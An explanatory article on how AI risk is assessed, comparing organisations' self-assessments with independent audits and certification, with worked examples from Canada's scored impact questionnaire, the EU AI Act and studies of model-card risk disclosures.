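# Self-assessment and independent audit of AI risk

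## Who assesses AI risk and what the terms mean

AI risk assessment is the attempt to establish what harm an AI system could do and whether the safeguards against it are good enough. The organisations that build or use AI systems do much of this work themselves. Outside auditors, certification bodies, regulators and academic researchers also examine the systems or the documents that describe them. The terms come from older fields, chiefly product certification, environmental planning and accounting, and writers on AI use them in different ways.

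A tool that ranks job applicants illustrates who could assess an AI system's risks. A software company develops the tool, and an employer licenses it, uses it to rank applications and interviews the people near the top of the list. If the ranking works against some group, its members may never find out, because rejected applicants rarely see the list.

The developer has the best access, since it holds the code, the training data and the test results. The employer knows less about the software but more about its own applicants and how its recruiters use a ranking. Either can consult an expert adviser, such as an occupational psychologist, who supplies subject knowledge but doesn't decide the outcome. Either can also pay a consultant to carry out the whole risk assessment. For example, HireVue, a vendor of automated job interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu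 and colleagues, 2022) recounts that HireVue controlled the scope of the work and how the results reached the public. ORCAA reviewed the documentation of only one of HireVue's hiring assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models.

A certification body offers a more formal assessment. Workday, which sells human-resources software, had the security firm Coalfire evaluate its AI processes against a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and had a second firm, Schellman, certify its AI programme to ISO 42001. That standard covers a company's management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to control its work, so the certificate does not show whether any particular ranking is sound.

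Regulators can audit AI tools themselves. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the UK, audited makers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024, with the companies' consent. It made 296 recommendations (Hunton, *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*), and the companies accepted all of them at least in part, according to the ICO (2024). Some of the tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names (BCLP, *AI Tools in Recruitment*, 2024).

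Uninvited researchers can also test the tool by sending it made-up applications that differ in a single detail and comparing the rankings. They have no inside access and sometimes face legal threats. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. AI tools can also be challenged in court. Workday must face claims in California that its software unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). These are allegations about what happened to applicants, which is a different question from the one Schellman answered.

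### Parties, audits and certificates

An impact assessment is a structured written account of whom an AI system could harm, how likely and how severe the harm is, and what the organisation that builds or uses the system does about it. If that organisation does the assessment itself, it is called a self-assessment, or first-party assessment. A second-party assessor has a commercial tie to the organisation, such as being its customer or hired consultant. A third-party assessor has no stake in the result except possibly a fee.

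Other sources define these categories differently. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard for this field, a consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. The second party is anyone with a user's interest in the product, including regulators who enforce consumer-protection law. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* gives government a separate, fourth role. Raji and colleagues treat the US Food and Drug Administration as a third party when it examines a medical AI tool before sale. The ICO's auditors could therefore be second, third or fourth party, depending on which source one follows.

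Whether an audit is called first-party or third-party matters less than who chose the assessor, who paid, who set the scope and who may publish. Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be functionally indistinguishable from a first-party one when the audited company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor sees, and little has to happen after the audit.

ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. A note to the definition adds that someone has to define those requirements before the audit begins.

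Conformity assessment is the broad term for demonstrating that something meets requirements. In regulated markets, it is the procedure that shows a product meets the law. A company may sometimes do this by its own declaration, but it cannot certify itself. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, management system or person meets a standard. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* defines it as a third-party activity. Accreditation is official recognition that a certification body, testing laboratory or inspection body is competent and impartial. Under EU law, a notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments when the law requires a third party.

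People in the industry confuse certification with accreditation. Workday (2025) announced that it had earned "two highly respected third party accreditations", one of them for ISO 42001. By the definitions in Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, Workday holds a certificate for ISO 42001, and only a body like Schellman could hold an accreditation.

The meaning of "audit" is disputed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for examinations that cover both the technology and the process behind it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "audit" more broadly, to cover an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A buyer who hears that a hiring tool "has passed an audit" learns little unless the vendor also says what the auditor examined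 and against which requirements.

### Checking a claim and looking for a harm

Suppose the developer of the ranking tool states that men and women reach the top tenth of the list at nearly equal rates. An outsider can check this by obtaining the rankings and recomputing the two rates.

Suppose that the same tool also pushes down people with gaps in their work history, many of whom were ill or were caring for a relative. The developer never thought to test for this, so its documents contain no claim about it to check. To find the problem, somebody has to think of the question, notice a pattern in the data, or listen to applicants who suspect something. An unknown harm is a harm like this one, which the assessing organisation had not identified when it wrote its assessment.

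Much of the formal vocabulary covers only the first activity. In the ISO/IEC standard, verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, and validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Both require a claim. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), acknowledges that verifying a company's claims has limited value if the company claims nothing, or claims only that it thought about safety before release. It therefore proposes auditing companies against outside standards as well, including informal best practice.

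This helps to the extent that the people who wrote the standard foresaw the harm. If they included a line about gaps in work history, the auditor will catch a harm that the developer didn't know about but someone else did. Without that line, the auditor can do everything correctly and still miss it.

An independent assessor can still fail to measure an important risk. NIST had no face recognition product to sell and had access to vendors' systems, but it tested them regularly for years without measuring whether error rates differed between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues describe this as an audit failure that lasted until outside researchers stepped in with Gender Shades, an audit by the Algorithmic Justice League. The differences NIST had missed were large, with Asian and African American people up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

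Raji and colleagues also note that impact assessments tend to be more open-ended than audits. An assessor can ask what a system might do to people beyond its stated function, while an auditor compares its behaviour with expectations already written down. Under most proposals, though, organisations carry out their own impact assessments. The party with the most to lose from finding unlisted harms therefore usually controls the method better suited to finding them, and outsiders are left with the narrower one. There are exceptions, since testers can depart from their script and a researcher working uninvited sets her own questions, though by convention her work does not count as an audit.

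### Where the practices come from

Impact assessments began with construction projects. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) explains that the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires developers of projects that take federal money or cross state lines to assess the environmental effects before they can get a permit. The process also let the public comment. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) credits it with opening up the decisions of closed agencies, although officials could still weigh the effects only piecemeal.

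Assessments of social, human-rights and cultural effects followed, as did privacy and data-protection impact assessments, which *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) treats as related to algorithmic impact assessments. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation made data-protection impact assessments a legal duty for some uses of personal data. In 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments modelled on environmental ones. According to *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022), agencies, the public and knowledgeable outsiders would develop the impact statement together over several rounds.

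Other fields adopted the written impact assessment more readily than the system of accountability around it. *A relationship and not a thing* concludes from the history of environmental assessment that who must answer to whom matters more than what the document contains. Lawsuits over environmental racism, for example, helped bring about an executive order that required agencies to consider environmental justice. When a company writes an impact assessment for its own files, no permit depends on it and the company's opponents don't have a copy.

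The outside audit developed from a different practice, the financial audit, in which management prepares the accounts and an accounting firm checks them against published rules. The best-known failure of financial auditing is the case of Enron, an energy company that paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing and overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more limited job auditors have.

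### What the rules ask for

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how often governments ask for outside assessment of AI. It counts individual provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, in laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. The twenty jurisdictions include the EU, the UK, Japan, India and Brazil. The sample excludes the United States and China because it covers only places that host no frontier developer.

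They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Ninety of these provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. The two sets overlap because some instruments let the organisation choose, so the figures cannot be added to give a total or read as a three-to-one split. Independent third parties tend to be involved at certification or conformity assessment rather than during development.

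The counting method limits what readers can conclude from the numbers. Schwab and colleagues made one record for each section of a law, guideline, strategy or bill, and split a section into several records only in a few circumstances, such as when its checks fall at different times. They counted a section only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something and named what that was. For example, they did not count a requirement to hold an annual audit without specifying what the auditor examines.

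The survey counts provisions, so a guideline that spreads its advice over a dozen sections outweighs a statute that imposes one hard duty in a single article. The Australian state of New South Wales accounts for thirteen of Australia's 25 provisions. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and just two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the model's developer to evaluate it. Others come from bills that no parliament has passed. The survey states that its counts show where rules are numerous, not where they are strong, and that it did not observe what anyone does in practice. It covers general-purpose AI and leaves out rules written for a single use, such as New York City's law on hiring tools, so its figures reveal little about hiring software. It supports the modest conclusion that, in the jurisdictions it covers, official texts on general-purpose AI that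 call for a check most often let the organisation check itself.

### How the two are meant to fit together

Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that self-assessment and outside audit do different jobs and depend on each other. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency that advises on communications policy, made this argument in March 2024 after collecting public comments. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) describes self-assessment as often the starting point for an independent evaluation, since insiders have access to the relevant material and, at that time, had more mature methods than outside evaluators. But it calls self-assessment "unlikely to be sufficient", because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would and often keep the results private.

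According to NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), independent evaluators can verify a company's claims about its system, measure the system against external benchmarks, or do both. The company's own assessment could be one of the main things they examine, to the extent that the company shares it. NTIA wanted a mix of internal and independent evaluation, and thought independent evaluation might be necessary for the riskiest systems.

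Commenters disagreed about self-assessment. BSA, a software trade association, warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly and uncover fewer problems if the law forced them to publish their internal assessments. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, argued that schemes relying mainly on auditing, especially by the company or its contractors, look strong on paper but in practice strengthen the largest firms and weaken regulators.

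Neither objection addresses the weakest point in the NTIA's account. An evaluator who starts from the company's assessment and verifies it will miss any harm the company never thought of, unless the evaluator brings a list of harms from somewhere else. The NTIA partly allows for this by suggesting that an audit ask whether the company sought the views of workers, consumers and affected communities, and whether it has adequate controls for new risks. But these questions are about the company's procedures, and a company can consult widely, record the answers, and still not have asked about gaps in a work history.

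## How an organisation assesses its own AI system

Most self-assessments of AI follow a similar order. Someone decides whether the system needs an assessment, describes the system, lists the people it could affect, rates the possible harms and picks safeguards. A manager then approves the result, and the organisation files or publishes it. The international standard for this work, ISO/IEC 42005 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, 2025), recommends steps for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI, but it does not impose any.

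ISO/IEC's final draft, dated January 2025, defines an impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" for considering an AI system's impacts on people and societies, so any such process qualifies, whatever the organisation concludes.

### From screening to filing

Screening means choosing which systems get a full assessment. ISO/IEC leave the choice to the organisation. If it wants to assess only its "high-risk" systems, it should write down what counts as high-risk and what triggers an assessment, and it can sort its systems with a shorter version of the assessment. The employer that licenses the applicant-ranking tool might have someone in human resources or the legal department fill in a one-page form. If the tool falls below the employer's threshold, it doesn't get a full assessment.

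If the tool goes forward, the assessor describes it. ISO/IEC 42005 has headings for the system's purpose, intended and unintended uses, data, algorithms and models, and the places and languages in which people will use it. The developer can fill in most of this from its own records, but the employer has to ask the developer for much of it.

The assessor then lists the people the system could affect, starting with those it affects directly. In the ranking example, applicants come first, followed by the recruiters who use the ranking. ISO/IEC suggest that the assessor talk to research, marketing, security and legal staff and to labour representatives, among others. Applicants could count as "other relevant interested parties", but the draft does not name them. If the assessor leaves out a group, such as applicants with gaps in their work history, nobody will rate the harms to that group.

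The organisation then rates each harm. ISO/IEC 42005 has a clause on setting thresholds and "impact scales", but lets the organisation choose the scales. A common method is to score severity and likelihood from one to five and multiply them. Suppose the employer sends anything above ten to a senior committee, and no one has tested the system yet. An assessor who guesses that unfair rejection has a severity of three and a likelihood of two gets six, so the committee never hears of it. If a colleague agrees on the severity but guesses a likelihood of four, the score is twelve and the harm goes to the committee.

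The standard also limits which harms belong in the document. The published edition uses the heading "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts", while an older contents list left in the marked-up final draft has "Actual and potential impacts". The new wording is easier to apply, since an assessor can't list everything that might happen. But it also gives an organisation a respectable reason for leaving out a harm it did not foresee.

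For each harm on the list, the team that runs the system picks a measure to reduce it, such as a test for bias, a human check on rejections or a way to appeal. ISO/IEC want the organisation to decide in advance who approves the finished assessment and who hears about disagreements. They also want people with the right experience and access to information to do the work, but they do not ask for an outsider. The organisation should keep its documentation up to date and share it with interested parties "where appropriate", so it can decide for itself whether to publish.

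The organisation should also consider a new assessment if the system's data, performance, users or legal setting change, and should finish it before making the change that prompted it. For the ranking tool, that would mean reassessing before the vendor installs a new model, which the employer can do only if the vendor tells it in advance.

### What companies say about doing it

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) looks at how companies carry out these steps. Berrick wrote it for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit with corporate members. The Forum read companies' public documents on AI governance in spring 2024. That summer it held a workshop with more than 20 member companies, from sectors such as software, travel and finance, followed by dozens of individual meetings and discussions at its regular events. In total it consulted more than 60 companies and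 promised them anonymity.

Companies typically took four steps, though not always in the same order: starting the assessment, gathering information about the model and system, weighing risks and benefits, and choosing and testing ways to manage the risks. Many now assess a system several times over its life. Increasingly, they give the job to the chief privacy officer, whose team already runs privacy assessments, although Berrick found that privacy teams aren't usually set up to handle AI on their own. Some companies reuse one assessment for several "comparable" uses, but it was unclear how similar those uses had to be.

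Many companies had trouble getting information from the suppliers of the models and systems they use. Berrick advises them to ask fewer questions, find someone at the supplier who knows the answers and, if that fails, consider a different product. This advice suits a company with some choice of supplier, but an employer that has already moved its recruitment onto one vendor's platform has less leverage.

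Companies also struggled to tell whether their safeguards had reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Some risks are subjective, many have no standard measure, and some systems operate in settings that nobody can fully specify in advance. Many companies found it hard to anticipate all the relevant risks, partly because general-purpose models have so many uses.

These findings come from companies that were willing to discuss their AI governance with a privacy organisation and were probably better prepared than most. The main findings refer to "many" and "some" companies without giving counts, and they do not separate developers from companies that only use AI, so the study can't show how common each problem is. It is still good evidence that the problems are real, since companies have little reason to invent difficulties with their own risk management.

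### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. The tool is an online questionnaire that scores a department's answers numerically, so it is possible to trace how those answers affect the outside scrutiny the department gets. The Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments, so the requirement does not apply to private employers.

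The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the official in charge of a programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, responsible for getting the questionnaire completed. The department fills it in at the start of design and again before launch, and publishes the final version. It must consult its lawyers, and the Secretariat also tells it to consult its privacy office and diversity specialists. The Secretariat amended the directive and expanded the questionnaire in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

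The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth the most (55 points), followed by those on the system's impact (52), the project (22), the system itself (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to mitigate the risks.

The risk points add up to a raw score. The department takes 15% off that score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level. The department then has to meet the requirements for that level, which at Level II and above include peer review by outside experts. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* gives the minimum numbers of experts.

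| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Approximate points out of 169 | Minimum number of expert reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | 0–42 | 0 |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | 43–84 | 1 |
| III (high) | 51–75% | 85–126 | 1 |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | 127–169 | 2 |

Suppose a department wants to use the applicant-ranking tool, and its answers on the form, which it completes itself, give a raw score of 48. That is 28.4% of 169, so the tool is at Level II and needs at least one expert reviewer. The department gets a 15% deduction if it earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6. With 61 points it gets no deduction and the tool stays at Level II, but one more point would reduce the score to 48 × 0.85 = 40.8, or 24.1%, and move the tool to Level I, which requires no expert review.

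Only systems that score slightly above a boundary can drop a level like this. A raw score of up to about 49 can fall from Level II to Level I, one between about 85 and 99 from III to II, and one between about 127 and 149 from IV to III. Going from IV to III cuts the minimum number of reviewers from two to one. Going from III to II does not change that number, but under the 2023 text of the directive it removed the requirements that a human make the final decision and that the head of the department approve the system.

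The deduction is all-or-nothing, so a department with 62 mitigation points benefits as much as one with 77. It also applies to the whole raw score, whichever risks the mitigation addresses, which means good record-keeping can offset a risk of discrimination.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate the risk when the question is about risk, because a department that doesn't know whether its tool creates barriers for disabled people scores the same as one that checked and found none. A harm that nobody in the department has thought of also adds nothing to the score.

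### A hiring tool that dropped a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has used its own questionnaire on a hiring tool. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a pilot of Knockri, commercial software that scores recorded job interviews. Knockri transcribes each answer, identifies work-related behaviours in the text and compares them with a list of behaviours for the quality the question is meant to measure. The score is the percentage of listed behaviours the candidate mentioned. The Secretariat planned to use Knockri on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. Staff in its human resources division filled in the questionnaire.

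The staff used an older version of the questionnaire, which had lower maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation, according to an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Knockri's raw score was 33, or 26.2%. A user of the tool calculated on GitHub that Level II began at 32 points on that scale, which put Knockri just inside it. But the staff had also given the project 37 points for mitigation, and a score of at least 80% of the maximum, or 36.8 points, earned a 15% deduction. This lowered the score to 28, or 22.2%, and put Knockri at Level I. The entry under "Peer review" is "None". At Level II, the Secretariat would have had to get at least one expert to review the system and publish the review or a summary of it.

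Losing any one of the 37 points would have cancelled the deduction, and at least two are open to question. The staff took one point for having "undertaken" a privacy impact assessment, but gave April 2024 as its estimated completion date. The Open Government Portal dates the questionnaire's release to 28 February 2024. They may have read "undertaken" as "begun". They took another point for removing identifying details from personal information, but the method they described was to delete the information after five years, or earlier on request, which would leave people identifiable until then.

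Most of the mitigation points had little to do with whether Knockri judges people fairly. Of the 37 points, 24 came from questions on procedural fairness, mostly about records such as audit trails, change logs and version numbers. A documented process for testing data for bias earned two points, regardless of what the tests found.

The risk answers are also debatable. Nineteen of the 33 raw points came from five answers about how the Secretariat had obtained the system and connected it to others: the algorithm was a trade secret, another organisation had developed it, outside parties had collected both the training data and the input data, and it would interface with other IT systems. The likely effects on people's rights, equality, health and economic interests got one point each because the staff rated them as "little to no impact". On economic interests, they reasoned that the number of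 job openings stays the same however an employer selects people, and that many candidates probably have jobs already. That is reasonable if the question is about the labour market as a whole, but it doesn't account for a candidate who misses out on the job because the software failed to understand her answer. The staff also answered "No" when asked whether the system would use personal information as input, although its input was recordings of candidates' voices, which they called personal information elsewhere on the form.

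The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described the same tool differently on another form. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* lists nine potential risks, including algorithmic bias against candidates because of disability or cultural differences, and inaccurate assessments that lead to unfair outcomes. On the scored questionnaire, the staff had answered "No" when asked whether the system would create or worsen barriers for people with disabilities.

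The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because one describes a possible risk and the other a likely impact. The privacy summary also concludes that safeguards should reduce the risks to a low level. The staff discussed algorithmic bias on the questionnaire, in a free-text answer that carried no points. They called it a minimal concern, partly because Knockri had supplied documents showing that its predictions worked equally well across demographic groups. The Secretariat intended to check for such differences itself "when technically feasible". The staff therefore knew about the risk of bias, but it barely affected the score that determined whether an outsider would review the system.

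Human resources advisers were to review every candidate whatever the score, and candidates could choose an in-person interview or appeal. With these safeguards, the pilot may well have been fair. But according to the Government of Canada, a peer reviewer's first job is to check the department's answers and confirm the impact level. If a deduction moves a system to Level I, there is no peer reviewer to check whether the department earned that deduction. The Secretariat can ask for documentary evidence, but in this case the Secretariat was also the department filling in the form.

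The deduction often makes no practical difference. An AI system at Public Services and Procurement Canada, another federal department, had its score reduced from 54 to 46, but it stayed at Level II, with at least one expert reviewer. Knockri is a single case and doesn't show how often systems lose their outside review in this way. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials who run the questionnaire describe it as a work in progress. The 2025 revision made more mitigation points available but kept the 80% threshold and the 15% deduction.

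### Two judgements the EU AI Act leaves to the organisation

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including recruitment. Under Article 6, as adopted in 2024, a provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) may conclude that its own system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. The system must not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

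A program that copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table might qualify as preparatory. The ranking tool almost certainly would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal characteristics is profiling. The boundary can still be hard to draw, because a table of dates makes a gap in someone's work history much easier to spot than it was in the CV, and the developer may not think of that as a risk.

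A provider that decides its AI system is not high-risk has to write down its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. It doesn't need outside approval first. An authority that later disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on how to classify systems under Article 6. These should leave providers less room for interpretation.

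Article 27 requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. In the 2024 text, these are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that licenses the ranking tool would have to do an assessment, while a supermarket chain using the same tool on far more applicants would not.

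The organisation describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harms they face, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar use, or on one by the provider. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results, but does not need the authority's approval.

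Neither duty has taken effect yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems under Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Article 27 applies only to systems on that list, so it is postponed too. The Article 6 exemption has little practical value until the duties it removes take effect.

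The amendments may also make it easier for an organisation to test its own AI system for bias. They extend the legal basis for processing certain personal data for this purpose, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employer that can't lawfully record applicants' ethnicity has trouble finding out whether its tool treats ethnic groups differently.

### The case for letting organisations assess themselves

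BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* sets out the industry's case. Many BSA members would have to pay for outside audits if the law required them, so the association has a financial interest in whether it does. Some of its arguments are good nonetheless.

BSA favours internal assessment, partly because a company's own staff may already understand the product, have the technical skills and be able to consult colleagues in other fields, whereas few outside auditors can make sense of a complex AI system. An internal impact assessment also prompts engineers to think about training data and testing while they can still change the product, and gives other teams a record they can use to raise concerns. BSA adds that internal assessment keeps trade secrets and customers' personal data inside the company, and that it costs less, which matters most to small firms. It thinks compulsory audits should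 wait until there are agreed international standards to audit against.

Early correction is the strongest argument for self-assessment, because an auditor who arrives just before launch can do little about a design decision made the previous year. The argument from inside knowledge holds for developers but is much weaker for organisations that buy their AI. Many of the companies Berrick consulted could not get what they needed from their suppliers, and the Canadian officials assessing Knockri relied on Knockri's own documents for evidence that it was unbiased. In such cases the organisation's own assessors are reading the vendor's material, much as an outsider would, and often have less expertise in testing AI.

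Confidentiality and cost are legitimate reasons for a company to prefer self-assessment, but they are little evidence that it finds the harms. On accountability, BSA notes that regulators can request a company's impact assessments during an investigation, which helps only once a regulator has a reason to investigate.

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, made the best-known argument for doubting that organisations will assess their own systems in the way the law intends. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he starts from the same fact as BSA, that only the people who build a system have the knowledge to assess it. Any law that requires assessments must therefore leave them a good deal of discretion. Drawing on organisational theory, Selbst predicts that companies will interpret the duty in light of what they already care about, such as avoiding liability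 and making a profit. A requirement to think hard about harm can then turn into a requirement to produce a document that protects the company. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, for example when a lawyer does her job by advising against writing down a speculative harm.

Selbst separates two aims of the laws that require assessments: getting companies to find and reduce harms early, and creating a record from which regulators and the public can learn. He expects the profit motive and fear of liability to hinder the search for harms, at least in the short term. But the record can still be valuable when companies comply only partly, and he thinks industry norms may improve over time.

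The Knockri questionnaire fits Selbst's account fairly well, although he writes about private companies and the Secretariat is a public body with no product to sell. The staff answered the questions and met the requirements for the level their score produced. The form did little to alert outsiders to the risk of bias, even though the same organisation listed that risk elsewhere. There is no evidence that anyone set out to reach 37 points. The staff may have answered each question in the way that seemed natural to people who wanted the pilot to go ahead, which is close to what Selbst would predict.

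The case also supports his more hopeful point. Because Canada publishes every answer and the points it earned, anyone can redo the sums, notice the unfinished privacy assessment and compare the two documents. Outsiders can't do this with an assessment that a private employer doesn't publish.

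## What self-reported assessments disclose and what they leave out

Canada is unusual in requiring departments to publish their assessments. Most AI developers decide what to tell the public, usually in a model card or system card, which describes a model or system, including its limits and risks. Two large studies have counted what developers include in these documents and in other reports on their own models. In New York, auditors and journalists have examined how completely government agencies report the AI tools they use.

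### Half a million model cards

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examines model cards on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share AI models. In July 2024 the site hosted 765,973 models, and 461,181 of them had a card. The researchers found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects in 64,116 of the cards, or 14%.

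About 85% of these sections contained nothing of substance. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the default template's request for details of the risks unanswered. Others only pointed to another model's card. Developers had described a risk in the remaining 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, but many had copied their text. After removing exact duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards with unique text about risk.

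In a snapshot from October 2022, 17% of 32,111 cards had a risk section, compared with 14% in 2024. The share of all cards in which developers had written something substantive about risk fell much further, from at least 13% to 2%. Most of the risk sections added between the two dates were blank templates.

Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of well-known ones and that their makers rely on the original model's card. That would make the omissions somewhat less worrying. But if a software company trains an existing language model on an employer's past hiring decisions to make a tool that ranks applicants, the original card can't describe what the model learned from those decisions.

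The 2% figure also counts every model equally, including experiments that almost nobody uses. The models with unique risk text averaged about 118,500 downloads, partly because the researchers kept the most downloaded card from each set of duplicates. People who choose a popular model probably find more about its risks than the 2% figure suggests.

Of the developers who reported risks, some warned only that a model "makes mistakes", while others described specific problems, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words) or a bias towards female anime characters. These specific warnings are the study's best evidence that self-reporting is useful, because a researcher drawing up a general list of AI risks would be unlikely to think of them, and users can act on them immediately.

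### Developers' concerns and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues then compared the risks developers reported with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks from 43 frameworks, mostly written by researchers. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of AI systems that caused harm or failed, and held 869 incidents in January 2025. The team sorted all three collections into the same seven categories and compared the percentage of each collection that fell into each category.

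Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks that developers mentioned and 27% of the incidents. Technical failures and limitations made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. Developers' two main concerns together accounted for about half of the incidents. The other five categories made up a smaller share of mentions than of incidents.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
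|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud and disinformation | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| False or misleading output | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The widest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Scams like this depend on realistic faces. One developer of a text-to-video model had listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk but did not explain what anyone might do with them.

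Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook misuse, probably because it depends on human behaviour that is hard to predict. This criticism fits developers better than researchers, whose 17% is not far below 22%. But unpredictability can't fully explain the developers' silence, because they could have looked up the many ways to misuse AI already described in the repository's frameworks. They may have thought misuse was the user's responsibility, or that a warning would put people off the model.

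GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the risks from the cards and sorted them into categories, which introduces some error. When the researchers tested it on the MIT repository, which people had already sorted by hand, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. Its most common mistake, made 32 times, was to label a risk as malicious use when the human label was something else, although some of those risks fitted both categories. Errors on that scale, about 3% of the repository, could explain much of the gap between researchers and incidents, but not the gap between 4% and 22%.

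Copying doesn't explain the result either. About nine in ten of the 37,401 mentions of risk in the comparison were repeats, but the main percentages are almost the same in the catalogue without duplicates.

The incident figures are harder to trust because they depend on what journalists choose to cover. A deepfake of a politician makes the news, while a slow loss of skill among workers who rely on AI usually doesn't. Many incidents also involve products unlike anything on Hugging Face, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. The comparison is therefore between warnings about one group of systems and failures of another.

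Percentages are also a poor measure of foresight. A developer who writes ten lines about bias and one about fraud has foreseen fraud, even though it makes up a small share of the list. And a developer can warn about discrimination in general without having thought of applicants with gaps in their work history. To learn whether model cards reveal harms in advance, someone would have to find the card for the model involved in each incident and check whether the developer had described that harm. Rao and colleagues did not do this, so their comparison shows which subjects developers write about but not which harms they failed to foresee.

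### What developers report when they release a model

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build on, so hobbyists matter much less here. The developers include Google, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The researchers collected 186 release reports, each combining everything a developer published about a model at its launch, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers tested rivals' models alongside their own. The researchers count the results for rivals as third-party, which is a loose use of the term because a competitor has a stake in the result.

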